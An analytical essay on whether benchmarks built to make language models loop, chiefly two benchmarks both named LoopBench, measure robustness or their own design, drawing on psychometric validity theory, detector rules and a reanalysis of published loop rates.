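# Benchmarks that induce failures in language models: do they measure robustness or their own construction?

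## What a failure-inducing benchmark is and what validity means

A language model is a program that continues text. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to measure what such programs can do. Most benchmarks count successes, such as the share of mathematics problems that a model solves. A failure-inducing benchmark instead counts how often a model shows one particular fault, such as inventing facts or repeating itself without end. Researchers build or select its prompts (the requests that the model receives) to cause that fault. They often read the resulting score as a measure of robustness, but a high failure rate could reflect the model, the choice of prompts, or both.

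In *Circular Reasoning*, for example, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-Reasoner for the square root of 484967 to 360 decimal places. They told it to be meticulous, skip no steps and show complete trial tables for every digit. The model started with a sensible method, then began repeating a block of digits and did not stop. The digits were also wrong, because 484967 is not a perfect square, so its root (about 696.4) is irrational and its decimals never settle into a repeating block.

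A model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Temperature sets how random that pick is. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often. The model stops when it picks an end marker or reaches the operator's output limit. DeepSeek-Reasoner is a reasoning model, meaning that its developers trained it to write out a long chain of working before it answers. One reply can run to many thousands of tokens, so there are many steps at which something can go wrong.

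Looping means repeating the same text or the same steps without progress, often until the reply is cut off at the output limit. Models can repeat sentences as well as digits. Duan and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, a puzzle about twelve people who each either lie or tell the truth. The model found two assignments that seemed to work, then wrote that a puzzle like this should have one solution and that it had probably made a mistake. It proposed another approach but kept returning to the same paragraph.

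DeepSeek-Reasoner's failure on the square root could have several explanations. The model may tend to get stuck repeating its recent output whatever it is writing, in which case the same thing could happen halfway through a contract or a debugging session. It may be unable to do arithmetic of this length, and produce repeated digits when it can no longer find the correct ones. (Its working does contain an arithmetic error, giving 484967 for 2<sup>17</sup> + 1, which is 131,073.) Or the problem may be the request, which requires hundreds of trial tables by hand. A single transcript can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither can a score over hundreds of similar prompts without evidence of another kind.

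### Robustness and three claims about it

NIST, the US standards agency, takes its definition of robustness from an international standard, under which a system is robust if it maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The definition doesn't specify which circumstances, or how large a drop in performance counts as a failure. A claim of robustness can be checked only if it specifies both, so robustness here means behaving acceptably across a stated range of conditions, judged by a stated criterion of failure. For looping, the range might be all temperatures from 0 to 1 and replies of up to 30,000 tokens, and the criterion might be repeating the same sentence ten times in a row.

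The criterion needs care because repetition can be correct. Duan and colleagues also asked models for 1 ÷ 193 to 250 decimal places. Those decimals repeat every 192 digits, so a correct answer starts repeating at the 193rd digit. The failure is continuing past the 250th.

People tend to use "robustness" for three different claims. To distinguish them, let p(m, c) be the probability that model m fails under condition c, where a condition is a prompt together with the settings.

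- An existence claim states that p(m, c) is above zero for at least one c. The model can fail in this way.
- A susceptibility claim states that one model has a higher average p than another over a chosen set of conditions. It fails more readily under that kind of pressure.
- A prevalence claim states how often a model fails in ordinary use. That is the sum of w(c) × p(m, c) over all conditions, where w(c) is the share of real requests that arrive under condition c.

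One transcript is enough for an existence claim if it includes the exact prompt, model version and settings, so that other people can try it. It doesn't matter how odd the prompt is. The claim is modest but still useful. Duan and colleagues point out that someone could use loop triggers to tie up a provider's computers, and such an attacker needs only one working prompt.

To compare how susceptible models are to a failure, a benchmark must test them with the same prompts, settings and criterion, and use enough prompts or repeated runs to rule out luck. The models' ranking must also hold under reasonable changes to the test, but it doesn't always. Duan and colleagues ran two reasoning models on their looping benchmark, LoopBench, under several sampling settings. At temperature 0.1, the least random setting, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92% of the prompts and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning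 on 53%. At temperature 1.0, the most random, the figures were 19% and 48%. On these results, which model is more robust depends on the sampling settings.

Prevalence depends on the weights w(c), which have to come from records or samples of actual use because no failure-inducing benchmark supplies them. These weights can affect the estimate more than anything else. Suppose a model loops on 12% of requests for hundreds of digits of a root, one request in 100,000 is of this kind, and the model never loops otherwise. Then about one request in 800,000 ends in a loop. If the tendency behind those loops also shows up in everyday coding work, the true figure could be thousands of times higher with the same benchmark score. NIST asks that accuracy figures come with test sets representative of expected use. A failure-inducing benchmark deliberately departs from expected use, so it can't support the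 third claim, though it can still support the first two.

In their summary, Duan and colleagues write that LoopBench "effectively exposes model fragility under specific reasoning patterns". The last four words make this a claim about susceptibility to those patterns, but a reader in a hurry will drop them and take it as a claim about what the model is like in general. Readers infer fragility from the loops in a transcript rather than observing it directly, and psychologists have spent seventy years studying when such an inference is sound.

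### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people, such as anxiety or hostility, that testers assume test performance reflects. Construct validity becomes the issue when no single outside measure is an adequate standard for the attribute being tested. In the paper's example, scores on a test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) If the tester only wants to predict sweating, the correlation is enough to show how well X does that. It isn't enough to show that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since an ambitious student would also sweat over a failed exam.

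So the tester needs more facts. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under electric shock, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, all of which fit the view that X measures anxiety. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or value orientation, which should correlate with ambition. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the positive ones, because they make it fairly safe to reject the rival interpretation that X measures ambition.

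A looping benchmark by itself is in the same position as test X after the first correlation. It shows only how often a model loops on those prompts. Anyone who wants to call that fragility must also show that the fragile models do worse in other situations, and that the score does not merely restate another trait, such as weak arithmetic. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) makes a parallel point about mathematics benchmarks. Users care more about whether a model can do mathematics, and so whether it can file their taxes, than about how it does on a given set of problems. But the latent factor models that psychologists use to infer a few abilities from many test scores tend to pick up little more than model size when researchers apply them unchanged to language models.

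The concern that a score reflects how the test was built is nearly as old as the theory. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as a "trait-method unit" because scores depend on both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. They reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of these different traits correlated between .63 and .78. When the same trait was measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test, the two measures correlated only between .10 and .16. The method therefore affected the scores far more than the trait did. In a looping benchmark, the trait is the tendency to loop, and the method is everything else, including the instruction to show each step, the length of the answer and the loop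 detector, which is the rule that decides whether an output counts as looping.

Later writers divide the evidence for construct validity into kinds. Five of them matter for failure-inducing benchmarks.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | A looping example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole of what the test claims to measure? | A test of looping in general includes prose and code as well as long sums. |
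| Ecological | Do the tasks and settings resemble real ones? | The prompts look like requests that users send, at the temperatures they use. |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast later behaviour that matters? | Models with high loop rates on the test go on to loop more often in customers' hands. |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other measures of the same construct? | Models that loop often on one benchmark also loop often on another with different tasks. |
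| Discriminant | Does the score stay apart from measures of other constructs? | Loop rates do not simply follow arithmetic ability or the length of the answers. |

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that these are all parts of one judgement, which applies to the meaning someone gives a score, not to the test itself. The same LoopBench result can therefore be good evidence that a model loops when it has to write out hundreds of digits, but poor evidence that it will loop in a customer's chat window.

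Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow. Duan and colleagues concede something like this when they list studying only high-precision arithmetic and recursive puzzles as a limitation. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores change for reasons unrelated to the construct. One form of it is irrelevant difficulty, as when a history test is written in prose so hard that poor readers fail it whatever they know about history. A looping benchmark would have this problem if an instruction to write out every intermediate quantity caused loops in a model that would otherwise have finished.

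Whether such an instruction is irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas. That skill is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but American curriculum standards treat it as part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Likewise, the demand for every step is an intended difficulty in a test of staying on track through very long answers, but in a test of sound reasoning it looks much more like the hard prose in the history test. Benchmark designers can settle this only by defining the construct before they read the scores.

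### How benchmark authors argue for validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how papers on language-model benchmarks support their claims. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened the abstracts and left 522. In a check on 50 papers, the model had wrongly rejected one of the nine relevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the claims.

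Of the 445 papers in the review, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared results with a more realistic setting. Another 28.5% used only constructed tasks, which the authors made up for the test, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The last figure is the worrying one for claims about susceptibility. If one model loops on 12 prompts out of 100 and another on 15, chance alone could easily account for the gap, and most benchmark papers don't help the reader see that. The share with constructed tasks is less serious than it sounds, because an invented task can establish that a failure exists just as well as a real one.

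The 31.2% figure probably makes the field look better than it is. The review's codebook records 119 benchmarks that reviewers judged realistic in themselves and only 23, about 5%, whose authors compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. The 31.2% seems to combine the two groups. Some of the other percentages are also uncertain. Bean and colleagues had two people read a random sample of 46 papers. The two readers agreed on how closely a task resembled real use only 32% of the time, and on whether the authors had assessed their benchmark's validity 54% of the time. It seems safe to conclude that validity evidence is patchy, but the decimal places in these percentages mean little.

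The review also includes no papers published after 2024, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Most tests written for reasoning models, including LoopBench, came later, and practice may have changed since.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings. They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask authors to explain any they skip. Applied to looping, the checklist would read roughly as follows.

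- Define the phenomenon. Authors say what counts as a loop and report digit loops and sentence loops separately.
- Measure only the phenomenon. They check whether the loops come from the required answer format, and whether the loop detector agrees with human readers.
- Build a representative set of items. They describe the whole space of tasks that the claim covers and sample from it, with reworded versions of the same prompt.
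- Acknowledge the limits of reused data. If the puzzles come from an older benchmark, they report how models do on the original.
- Prepare for contamination, which happens when test items leak into a model's training data. They keep some prompts private.
- Use statistics to compare models. Each loop rate comes with a margin of error.
- Analyse the errors. They read the looping transcripts and ask whether something else, such as an unsolvable puzzle, explains them.
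- Justify construct validity. They argue the case from the definition, through the tasks and the scoring, to the claim.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics word problems, as an example. They approve of the clear description of the task, the newly written questions and the comparison of models over several runs, but they also find gaps. The problems call for reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. GSM8K's developers saw that arithmetic could distort the scores and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build that help into the benchmark, and would also measure how much of the difficulty comes from reading and how much from logic. Models do markedly worse on fresh questions of the same type, which suggests that the originals had leaked into training data, and GSM8K's developers did not analyse the errors.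 Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that the case is weaker when people take the score as a measure of logical reasoning. Researchers who build a looping benchmark have to justify a similar step when they use loops on square roots and puzzles to draw conclusions about the stability of a model's reasoning.

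## How benchmarks that induce looping are built and scored

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench from two kinds of request that they had noticed made reasoning models loop: arithmetic carried to hundreds of digits, and puzzles in which each step depends on many earlier ones. They divided these into seven task types and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, write 100 prompts for each, for a total of 700.

| Task type | An item printed in the paper |
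|---|---|
| Square root | √99980001 to 700 decimal digits, one digit at a time |
| Long division | 1 ÷ 13,631 to 350 digits |
| Newton's iteration (refining a guess by a fixed formula) | The fifth root of 590255551 to 500 digits |
| Truth-teller puzzle | Thirty people in a circle each state that exactly two of the next three are lying |
| Logical paradox | Sixteen logicians in a grid deduce hidden numbers over 36 rounds |
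| Tower of Hanoi | Move 20 disks between rods, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one |
| Path planning | The shortest route through a four-dimensional grid with blocked points |

GPT-5's drafts had to pass two filters. Arithmetic items could ask for at most 500 digits, and every item had to need a long derivation, typically more than 100 steps, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Neither filter checks that an item has an answer, which turns out to matter. (The paper's ethics statement describes LoopBench as drawn entirely from public benchmarks, which is hard to square with GPT-5 having written it.)

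Every prompt opens with the same instruction, which tells the model to act as a by-the-book calculator or algorithm expert and work "without skipping any steps or omitting any intermediate quantities". Duan and colleagues added it to stop models from using remembered shortcuts instead of working through the derivation. That is a fair aim, since a model that recalls a formula avoids the pressure the test is meant to apply.

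But the instruction also rules out reasonable shortcuts, such as writing "and so on" or putting a bar over a repeating decimal. The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi item allows a clear description of the pattern in place of all 1,048,575 moves, but the opening instruction more or less forbids it. The Newton item can't be completed at all if the instruction is taken literally. Multiplying two 500-digit numbers by the school method takes 250,000 one-digit products, and each round of Newton's method needs several such multiplications. No model could write all that out within its output limit.

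### Sampling settings and detection rules

Duan and colleagues ran the open models, whose files anyone can download, under three settings. The conservative one has a temperature of 0.1 and lets the model choose only among the five likeliest tokens. The balanced setting has a temperature of 0.6 and fifteen tokens, and the explorative one 1.0 and thirty. A further cut-off, called top-p, keeps only the likeliest tokens that together make up 95% of the probability in the conservative setting and 90% in the other two. They reached the models that they class as closed through the makers' online services, and kept the default settings there. (Anyone can download some of these models too, including DeepSeek's, so "closed" here describes how the researchers ran a model.)

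All three settings for open models include a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes any token already in the text somewhat less likely to appear again. The stated reason is to imitate ordinary deployment. The penalty probably does little to prevent repeated digits. A long calculation uses all ten digits within a line or two. After that, in a model that writes one digit per token, the penalty applies to every digit, so it can't do much to steer the model away from repeating a block of digits.

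LoopBench has a separate detection rule for each kind of loop. A numerical loop is a block of digits, *l* tokens long, that occurs *k* times in a row, with *k* × *l* > 500. The threshold is 500 because no item in the benchmark should need more than 500 digits, so a longer run of repeats can't be part of a correct answer. A statement loop repeats one or more whole sentences, and the rule counts the repeats regardless of sentence length. Duan and colleagues set that threshold by trial, aiming to catch a model that restates old thoughts without making progress.

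Suppose an item asks for 1 ÷ 7 to 500 digits. The correct answer, 0.142857142857…, is repetitive and contains 83 full copies of the block 142857. These make up 498 of the 500 digits, which puts the answer two digits below the numerical threshold.

In the working, long division of 1 by 7 goes through the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 and then repeats them. A model that follows the instruction and gives each step its own sentence will write the same six sentences 83 times. Any workable threshold for statement loops would count this correct reply as a failure, unless the model numbers the steps.

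The rule for numerical loops also sets its cap in digits but its threshold in tokens. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 models put up to three digits in a token, so a Llama model can write about 1,500 repeated digits before the rule applies. The mismatch matters only when a long repetition eventually ends, as at least one LoopBench item requires.

### Items whose answers repeat or don't exist

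The square root item in the table above asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99980001. That number is 9999 squared, so all 700 digits are zeros. The request exceeds the benchmark's cap of 500. For a model that uses one token per digit, the correct answer repeats the same token 700 times, and LoopBench would record it as a numerical loop. The required working also repeats, with 700 steps that each have a trial digit of 0 and a remainder of 0.

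The numerical score contains some false alarms, but the published items don't show how many of the 100 square-root items have this fault. Only about one number in 20,000 of that size is a perfect square, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have picked this one by chance, and it may have written others. The other arithmetic items in the paper are sound in this respect. √484967 and the two Newton roots are irrational, 1 ÷ 13,631 doesn't begin to repeat within 350 digits, and only the last 58 of the 250 digits requested for 1 ÷ 193 are a repeat.

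Duan and colleagues also present a method for predicting loops before they start. They exclude numerical loops from it because such repetition is "often an intrinsic requirement of calculation". But the benchmark's totals count numerical loops in full, and rely on the 500-digit cap to separate legitimate repetition from the rest.

A different fault is that several of the puzzles can't be solved. In the path-planning item, every point except the start and the goal is off limits if its four coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. The sum is 0 at the start and 36 at the goal, and each move changes it by 1, so every route has to pass through a point with the sum 3, and all of those are blocked. In the logicians item, the host announces that every row adds up to 50. Each logician can see the other three numbers in the row and could name the missing one in the first round, but the prompt requires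 all of them to stay ignorant for 35 rounds.

The paper prints transcripts of four statement loops, and three of these also come from defective puzzles:

- Phi-4-reasoning-plus looped on a puzzle about sixteen numbers at the corners of a four-dimensional cube. One condition makes the numbers add up to 272 and another makes them add up to 136.
- A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's reasoning looped on a Tower of Hanoi with 18 disks, in which the first disk may move only once. If that is the smallest disk, it has to move at least 131,072 times, and numbering the disks from the largest doesn't rescue the puzzle. The model wrote that the problem was perhaps impossible as stated, then kept looking for another reading.
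- Qwen3-32B looped on the puzzle about twelve liars and truth-tellers after rejecting its own two solutions. The puzzle has exactly two, and the model's counts of truth-tellers, five in one and four in the other, are right.

In the remaining transcript, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had to find a shortest path on a grid that wraps around at the edges. The answer is 21 moves. The model wrote that the direct path was 21, then kept recounting.

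Looping on a broken puzzle is still a failure, because the model could give a short, correct reply that the puzzle has no solution, or that it has two. Real users ask flawed questions too. But such items measure whether a model will stand by its finding that a question is flawed when the prompt implies otherwise. LoopBench's stated purpose is to test whether a model can keep track of a long derivation, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. GPT-5 could also write a sound puzzle. The truth-teller item in the table, with thirty people in a circle, has three solutions, and the solver must find all of them.

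### LoopBench scores

The table shows unweighted averages of the published rates, with open models at the balanced setting. Base models are trained only to continue text, and instruct models are then trained further to follow requests. The closed models can run with thinking on, as reasoning models, or off.

| Models | How many | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Both together, lowest to highest |
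|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, reasoning | 12 | 19.9% | 17.4% | 15.4% to 62.0% |
| Open, base | 3 | 18.2% | 1.3% | 15.6% to 22.3% |
| Open, instruct | 5 | 20.9% | 0.8% | 17.9% to 25.3% |
| Closed, thinking on | 6 | 11.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% to 23.4% |
| Closed, thinking off | 6 | 12.3% | 0.4% | 6.7% to 20.8% |

Numerical loops are about equally common in all three classes of open model. Statement loops occur mainly in the reasoning models. The rate of statement loops is between 25% and 45% in four models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of its R1 model, and between 4% and 13% in the other eight reasoning models.

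About 92% of loops in closed models are numerical. With thinking off, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced no statement loops. Turning thinking on raised the statement-loop rate in all six products, which fits the pattern in the open models, but for Gemini and Claude the rise was two items in 700. Only MiMo-V2-Flash has a worrying rate, at 4.9%. So LoopBench in effect tests closed models on writing out long strings of digits, and its score depends on the less reliable of the two detection rules. It provides very little evidence about whether these models' reasoning in words gets stuck. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced most of them.

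More explorative sampling reduces statement loops much more than numerical loops. Across the twelve open reasoning models, the average rate of statement loops falls from 26.4% at the conservative setting to 17.4% at the balanced one and 3.1% at the explorative one, while the rate of numerical loops falls from 27.7% to 19.9% and then 18.0%. The settings change the temperature and the number of available tokens together, so these declines may not be due to temperature alone. LoopBench results are better cited as two separate rates, because the difference between the two kinds of loop isn't visible in a single total.

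The names of the two kinds of loop describe the repeated text, which need not match the task. At the conservative setting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell into numerical loops on 51.4% of the 700 items, or about 360. Only 300 items are arithmetic, so at least 60 of those loops came from puzzles. The published tables give one figure for all seven task types, so they don't show which tasks cause the loops.

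LoopBench also doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a model that writes forty digits and stops, or immediately gives a wrong answer, gets a perfect score. Some of the closed models' advantage could come from a tendency to stop unreasonable tasks early. Many users would welcome that, but it isn't the same as staying accurate through a long calculation.

### LoopGuard's two benchmarks

In April 2026, another team (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) published a benchmark also called LoopBench. They introduced it in *LoopGuard* to test a repair for loops in long documents. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the key-value cache, and LoopGuard deletes parts of that cache when the output starts to repeat. The team wrote two sets of prompts to cause loops reliably for this test.

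LoopBench-DC has 300 prompts, averaging 3,853 tokens. Each contains a long, repetitive news text and asks for a list of the people, organisations, places and events in it. Every entry must give a name, a Wikipedia address and a type in a fixed JSON format. In one printed example, the text is a television broadcast about a Chinese balloon over the United States. The model listed the Pentagon and the State Department, then agencies with no part in the story, such as the Department of Agriculture, and then the Air Force Academy over and over.

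The 200 prompts in LoopBench-RI average 5,376 tokens. Each contains a long story and a procedure for interpreting it, which is to draft an interpretation, correct it, expand it, and repeat. The prompt also includes one or two finished rounds and ends with the heading of the next draft, so the model has to continue the cycle immediately.

Xu and colleagues always used greedy decoding and stopped every reply at 2,500 tokens. Their detector requires three things together:

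- At most 20% of the tokens in the reply are distinct.
- A standard compression program shrinks the text to 12% of its size or less, which happens only when the text is highly repetitive.
- The reply is at least 2,480 tokens long, and so has practically run into the limit.

The tests used two very small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B. Without the repair, both looped on every DC prompt, and on 93.5% and 94.7% of the RI prompts, respectively. With the repair, the rates were between 1.3% and 2.7%.

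This is a sensible way to test a repair. The more often a model fails without the repair, the more room there is to see an improvement, and greedy decoding lets anyone reproduce the result exactly. Xu and colleagues also wanted unambiguous tasks, so that a loop would reflect how the model generates text and not a misreading of the question. But the benchmark is almost useless for comparing models, because it can't distinguish between two that fail nearly every time.

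The DC prompts resemble real work, because companies use models to extract names from messy text. But their format slightly biases the detector. Every entry repeats the same three field names, so even a correct list has few distinct tokens, and a long one may also reach the length limit. In that case, only the compression test is left to distinguish a correct list from a loop.

RI is much harder to defend. Its procedure ends in "repeat" with no stopping point, so a model that follows it will reach the limit and meet the length condition. The model can avoid meeting the other two conditions only by finding enough new things to say about the same story in each round. With the repair in place, Qwen3-1.7B stopped after 1,412 tokens on average. A model that stops has abandoned the procedure, though Xu and colleagues treat such early endings as a natural finish. On these prompts, the score therefore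 rewards a model that stops following its instructions over one that keeps following them but repeats itself.

### Other loop detectors

Other researchers count loops by other rules. The differences partly reflect what each detector is for.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models on competition mathematics. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (Liquid AI, July 2026) describes a repair called Antidoom, which trains a model on examples of its own loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) examines Google's Gemma 4 models, which loop when writing long factual lists.

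| Study | What counts as a loop | Sampling | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Digits: a block repeats back to back for more than 500 tokens. Sentences: a group repeats more often than a set threshold | Temperature 0.1, 0.6 or 1.0, with a repetition penalty | Scoring models |
| Xu and colleagues | Few distinct tokens, high compressibility and a reply close to the length limit | Greedy | Testing a repair |
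| Pipis and colleagues | The same run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times anywhere in the reply (10 times for instruct models) | Temperatures from 0 to 1.0, no repetition penalty | Comparing models and temperatures |
| Liquid AI | A section repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters | Low temperature | Finding examples to train on |
| *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* | A fixed rule, the same for every prompt, that covers two forms called tight and soft loops | Temperature 0.7, no repetition penalty | Testing a repair |

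The correct answer to 1 ÷ 7 is a loop under some of these rules but not others. With one token per digit, any run of 30 digits repeats every six digits and appears about 79 times, so the answer is a loop under the rule that Pipis and colleagues use. It is also a loop under Liquid AI's rule. On its own, the answer is not a loop under LoopBench's numerical rule, or under LoopGuard's, because it ends long before the length limit.

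Rules for detecting loops can also give different results on a correct solution to the Tower of Hanoi. The optimal solution never contains the same sequence of moves twice in a row, but short sequences recur throughout it. A rule that looks for consecutive repeats would therefore pass the solution. If the model doesn't number its moves, a rule that counts repeats anywhere in the reply would flag it after a few hundred moves.

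No detector is right for every purpose. A false alarm does Liquid AI little harm, since it only adds a poor example to a large training set, but in a benchmark it becomes part of a model's published score.

Pipis and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule can matter by rescoring replies generated at temperature 0 under looser and stricter versions of their own rule. Under the standard rule, the reasoning model QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its replies. The figure rose to 49% under a rule that counted a reply as looping if a run of 10 tokens appeared 10 times. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a much smaller model, went from 30% to 84% and overtook two models that had looped more under the standard rule. The researchers read some of the extra cases and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as an algebraic expression the model had good reason to repeat.

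Smaller changes to the standard rule made much less difference. They left the order of the models almost unchanged, though Pipis and colleagues report no change at all. When they required 60 repeats instead of 20, the rate for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output fell from 37% to 22%, which put it below OpenThinker3-1.5B at 27%. When a benchmark publishes results under only one rule, as LoopBench does, readers can't tell whether its ranking would hold under another.

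A newer approach relies on written instructions for judging each reply. *Right On Q* (2026) counts text as looping if one unit repeats at least about eight times in a row, or if the stuck stretch runs to about 1,000 characters. The instructions exempt a finite table or list of cases that serves a purpose and then stops, but not a list that keeps testing values long after the answer is settled. On replies to competition mathematics problems, agreement on the labels was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The exemption's wording doesn't quite cover 700 zeros after a decimal point, but its intent does, because the reply stops at the length the question asked for.

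These rules also miss most loops in which a model keeps repeating a failed argument in different words, because they check for repeated text. *Right On Q* excludes such cases on purpose, and Xu and colleagues list them as a limitation of their method. If looping includes repeating the same steps without progress, a text-based count can be too low for one model and too high for another.

### Applying pressure and creating the failure

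Benchmarks that induce looping are meant to make failure likely, so a high failure rate is not a flaw in itself. Evaluators should check whether each item allows a reply that obeys all the instructions, fits within the output limit and passes the detector. A loop is the model's own failure if such a reply exists; otherwise, the benchmark has caused some of the failures it counts.

Many of the design choices pass this check. Asking for 350 digits of a long division is tedious, but a correct reply exists and the detector would accept it. Low temperature is also a legitimate source of pressure, provided that the setting is reported next to the score, as it is in LoopBench. Choosing task types that are known to cause trouble is legitimate too. Duan and colleagues argue that standard tests overlook this weakness, and their results support this. At the balanced setting, none of the models looped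 on more than 10% of the items in two established hard benchmarks. Studying how loops begin requires many examples, and LoopBench produced at least 50 statement loops in each of eight models. The paper also includes screenshots of loops in the Qwen phone app and on the website of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, so the failure also occurs outside laboratory set-ups.

Other choices fail this test. Any complete reply to √99980001 triggers the numerical rule if the model writes one digit per token. A complete reply to the Newton item would be too long to be feasible if the model followed the opening instruction literally. RI comes close to failing the test on every prompt, because the model must either continue forever or disobey the prompt.

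The unsolvable puzzles are a borderline case, since a model can pass by saying that they are unsolvable. They would make a useful test if they were scored separately. Mixing them with solvable puzzles makes it impossible to distinguish a model that loses track of its reasoning from one that finds the right answer but doesn't settle on it.

Most of these flaws would be easy to fix. A short program can check whether a number is a perfect square, whether a grid has a path, and how many solutions a truth-teller puzzle has. Inspecting the items can't show how many of the loops depend on the instruction to skip no steps. That would require running the same 700 items with and without the instruction, and Duan and colleagues report no such comparison.

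## Whether scores agree across benchmarks

If LoopBench measures a general tendency to loop, the models that loop most on it should also loop most on tests that nobody designed to cause looping. Duan and colleagues published each model's looping rate on LoopBench and on two such tests, AIME 2025 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students) and 200 questions from SuperGPQA (graduate-level exam questions in 285 disciplines). They did not compare the rankings, so the correlations below are a new analysis of their figures.

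The analysis covers the twelve open reasoning models at the balanced setting. It excludes closed models because they loop too rarely outside LoopBench to rank. Six closed products, each tested with thinking on and off, produced a total of three loops in 2,400 SuperGPQA replies. The table shows ranks in brackets, with 1 for the model that loops most. Tied models share the average of the ranks they occupy.

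| Model | Statement loops, LoopBench | Statement loops, SuperGPQA | Numerical loops, LoopBench | Numerical loops, SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% (1) | 6.0% (2) | 17.1% (8) | 1.5% (3.5) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% (2) | 6.25% (1) | 19.1% (6) | 1.0% (6) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% (3) | 4.5% (3) | 14.0% (10) | 0% (11) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.6% (4) | 2.5% (4) | 16.9% (9) | 0% (11) |
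| Phi-4-reasoning | 13.4% (5) | 0% (9.5) | 27.8% (2) | 3.0% (1) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 12.0% (6) | 0% (9.5) | 29.9% (1) | 2.5% (2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% (7) | 1.5% (5) | 18.9% (7) | 1.0% (6) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 8.7% (8) | 0.5% (6) | 13.7% (11) | 1.5% (3.5) |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.3% (9) | 0% (9.5) | 9.1% (12) | 0% (11) |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8% (10) | 0% (9.5) | 24.3% (4) | 0.5% (8.5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% (11) | 0% (9.5) | 22.0% (5) | 0.5% (8.5) |
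| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% (12) | 0% (9.5) | 26.4% (3) | 1.0% (6) |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If a and b are a model's two ranks, which both average 6.5 here, then

ρ = Σ(a − 6.5)(b − 6.5) / √[Σ(a − 6.5)² × Σ(b − 6.5)²]

For statement loops, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has ranks 1 and 2, which are 5.5 and 4.5 below the mean rank of 6.5, so it adds (−5.5) × (−4.5) = 24.75 to the numerator of ρ. The twelve products sum to 108.5 and the squared deviations sum to 143 and 125.5, so ρ = 108.5 / √(143 × 125.5) = 0.81. For numerical loops, ρ = 77 / √(143 × 138) = 0.55.

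Within LoopBench, the rankings for statement loops and numerical loops disagree, with a correlation of −0.20. Campbell and Fiske wanted measurements of one trait by two methods to agree better than measurements of two traits by one method. These figures meet that condition, which supports treating the two kinds of loop as separate tendencies.

### How much data the agreement rests on

One reply is worth 0.5 percentage points on SuperGPQA, and six of the twelve models have no statement loops there at all. A model with no loops in 200 replies could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so the models tied at zero may differ. (The 6.25% in the table isn't a whole number of replies out of 200, so it may be an average over runs or a misprint.)

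The first four models in the table produced about nine in ten of the statement loops on SuperGPQA. All four were trained on R1's output, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Without them, the correlation for statement loops falls from 0.81 to 0.26, and that lower figure rests on four loops in 1,600 replies. AIME produced too few statement loops to settle the matter. Its correlation with LoopBench for these loops is 0.80, but seven of the eight loops came from the same four models.

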